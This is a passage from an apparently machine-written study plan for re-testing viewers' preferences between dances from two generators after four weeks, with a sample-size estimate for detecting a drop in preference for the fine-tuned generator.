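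About four weeks later, the company should invite the viewers back to watch the same pairs in the opposite order. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes research in which ratings fell as people judged the same thing repeatedly, and other research in which exposure raised liking. Comparing the two generators cancels out any such change that affects both equally. Each group should also see one new pair, to help separate the effect of repetition from other changes during the month.

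If 60 of the 80 people return, they will provide 300 second choices. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 230 independent repeated choices if 30% of answers change, so the company could miss a smaller fall. A large fall would suggest that the fine-tuned dances' appeal depends on a first impression. That would be a serious fault in a song meant to be played for years, but less serious in a dance that most of the audience will see once.
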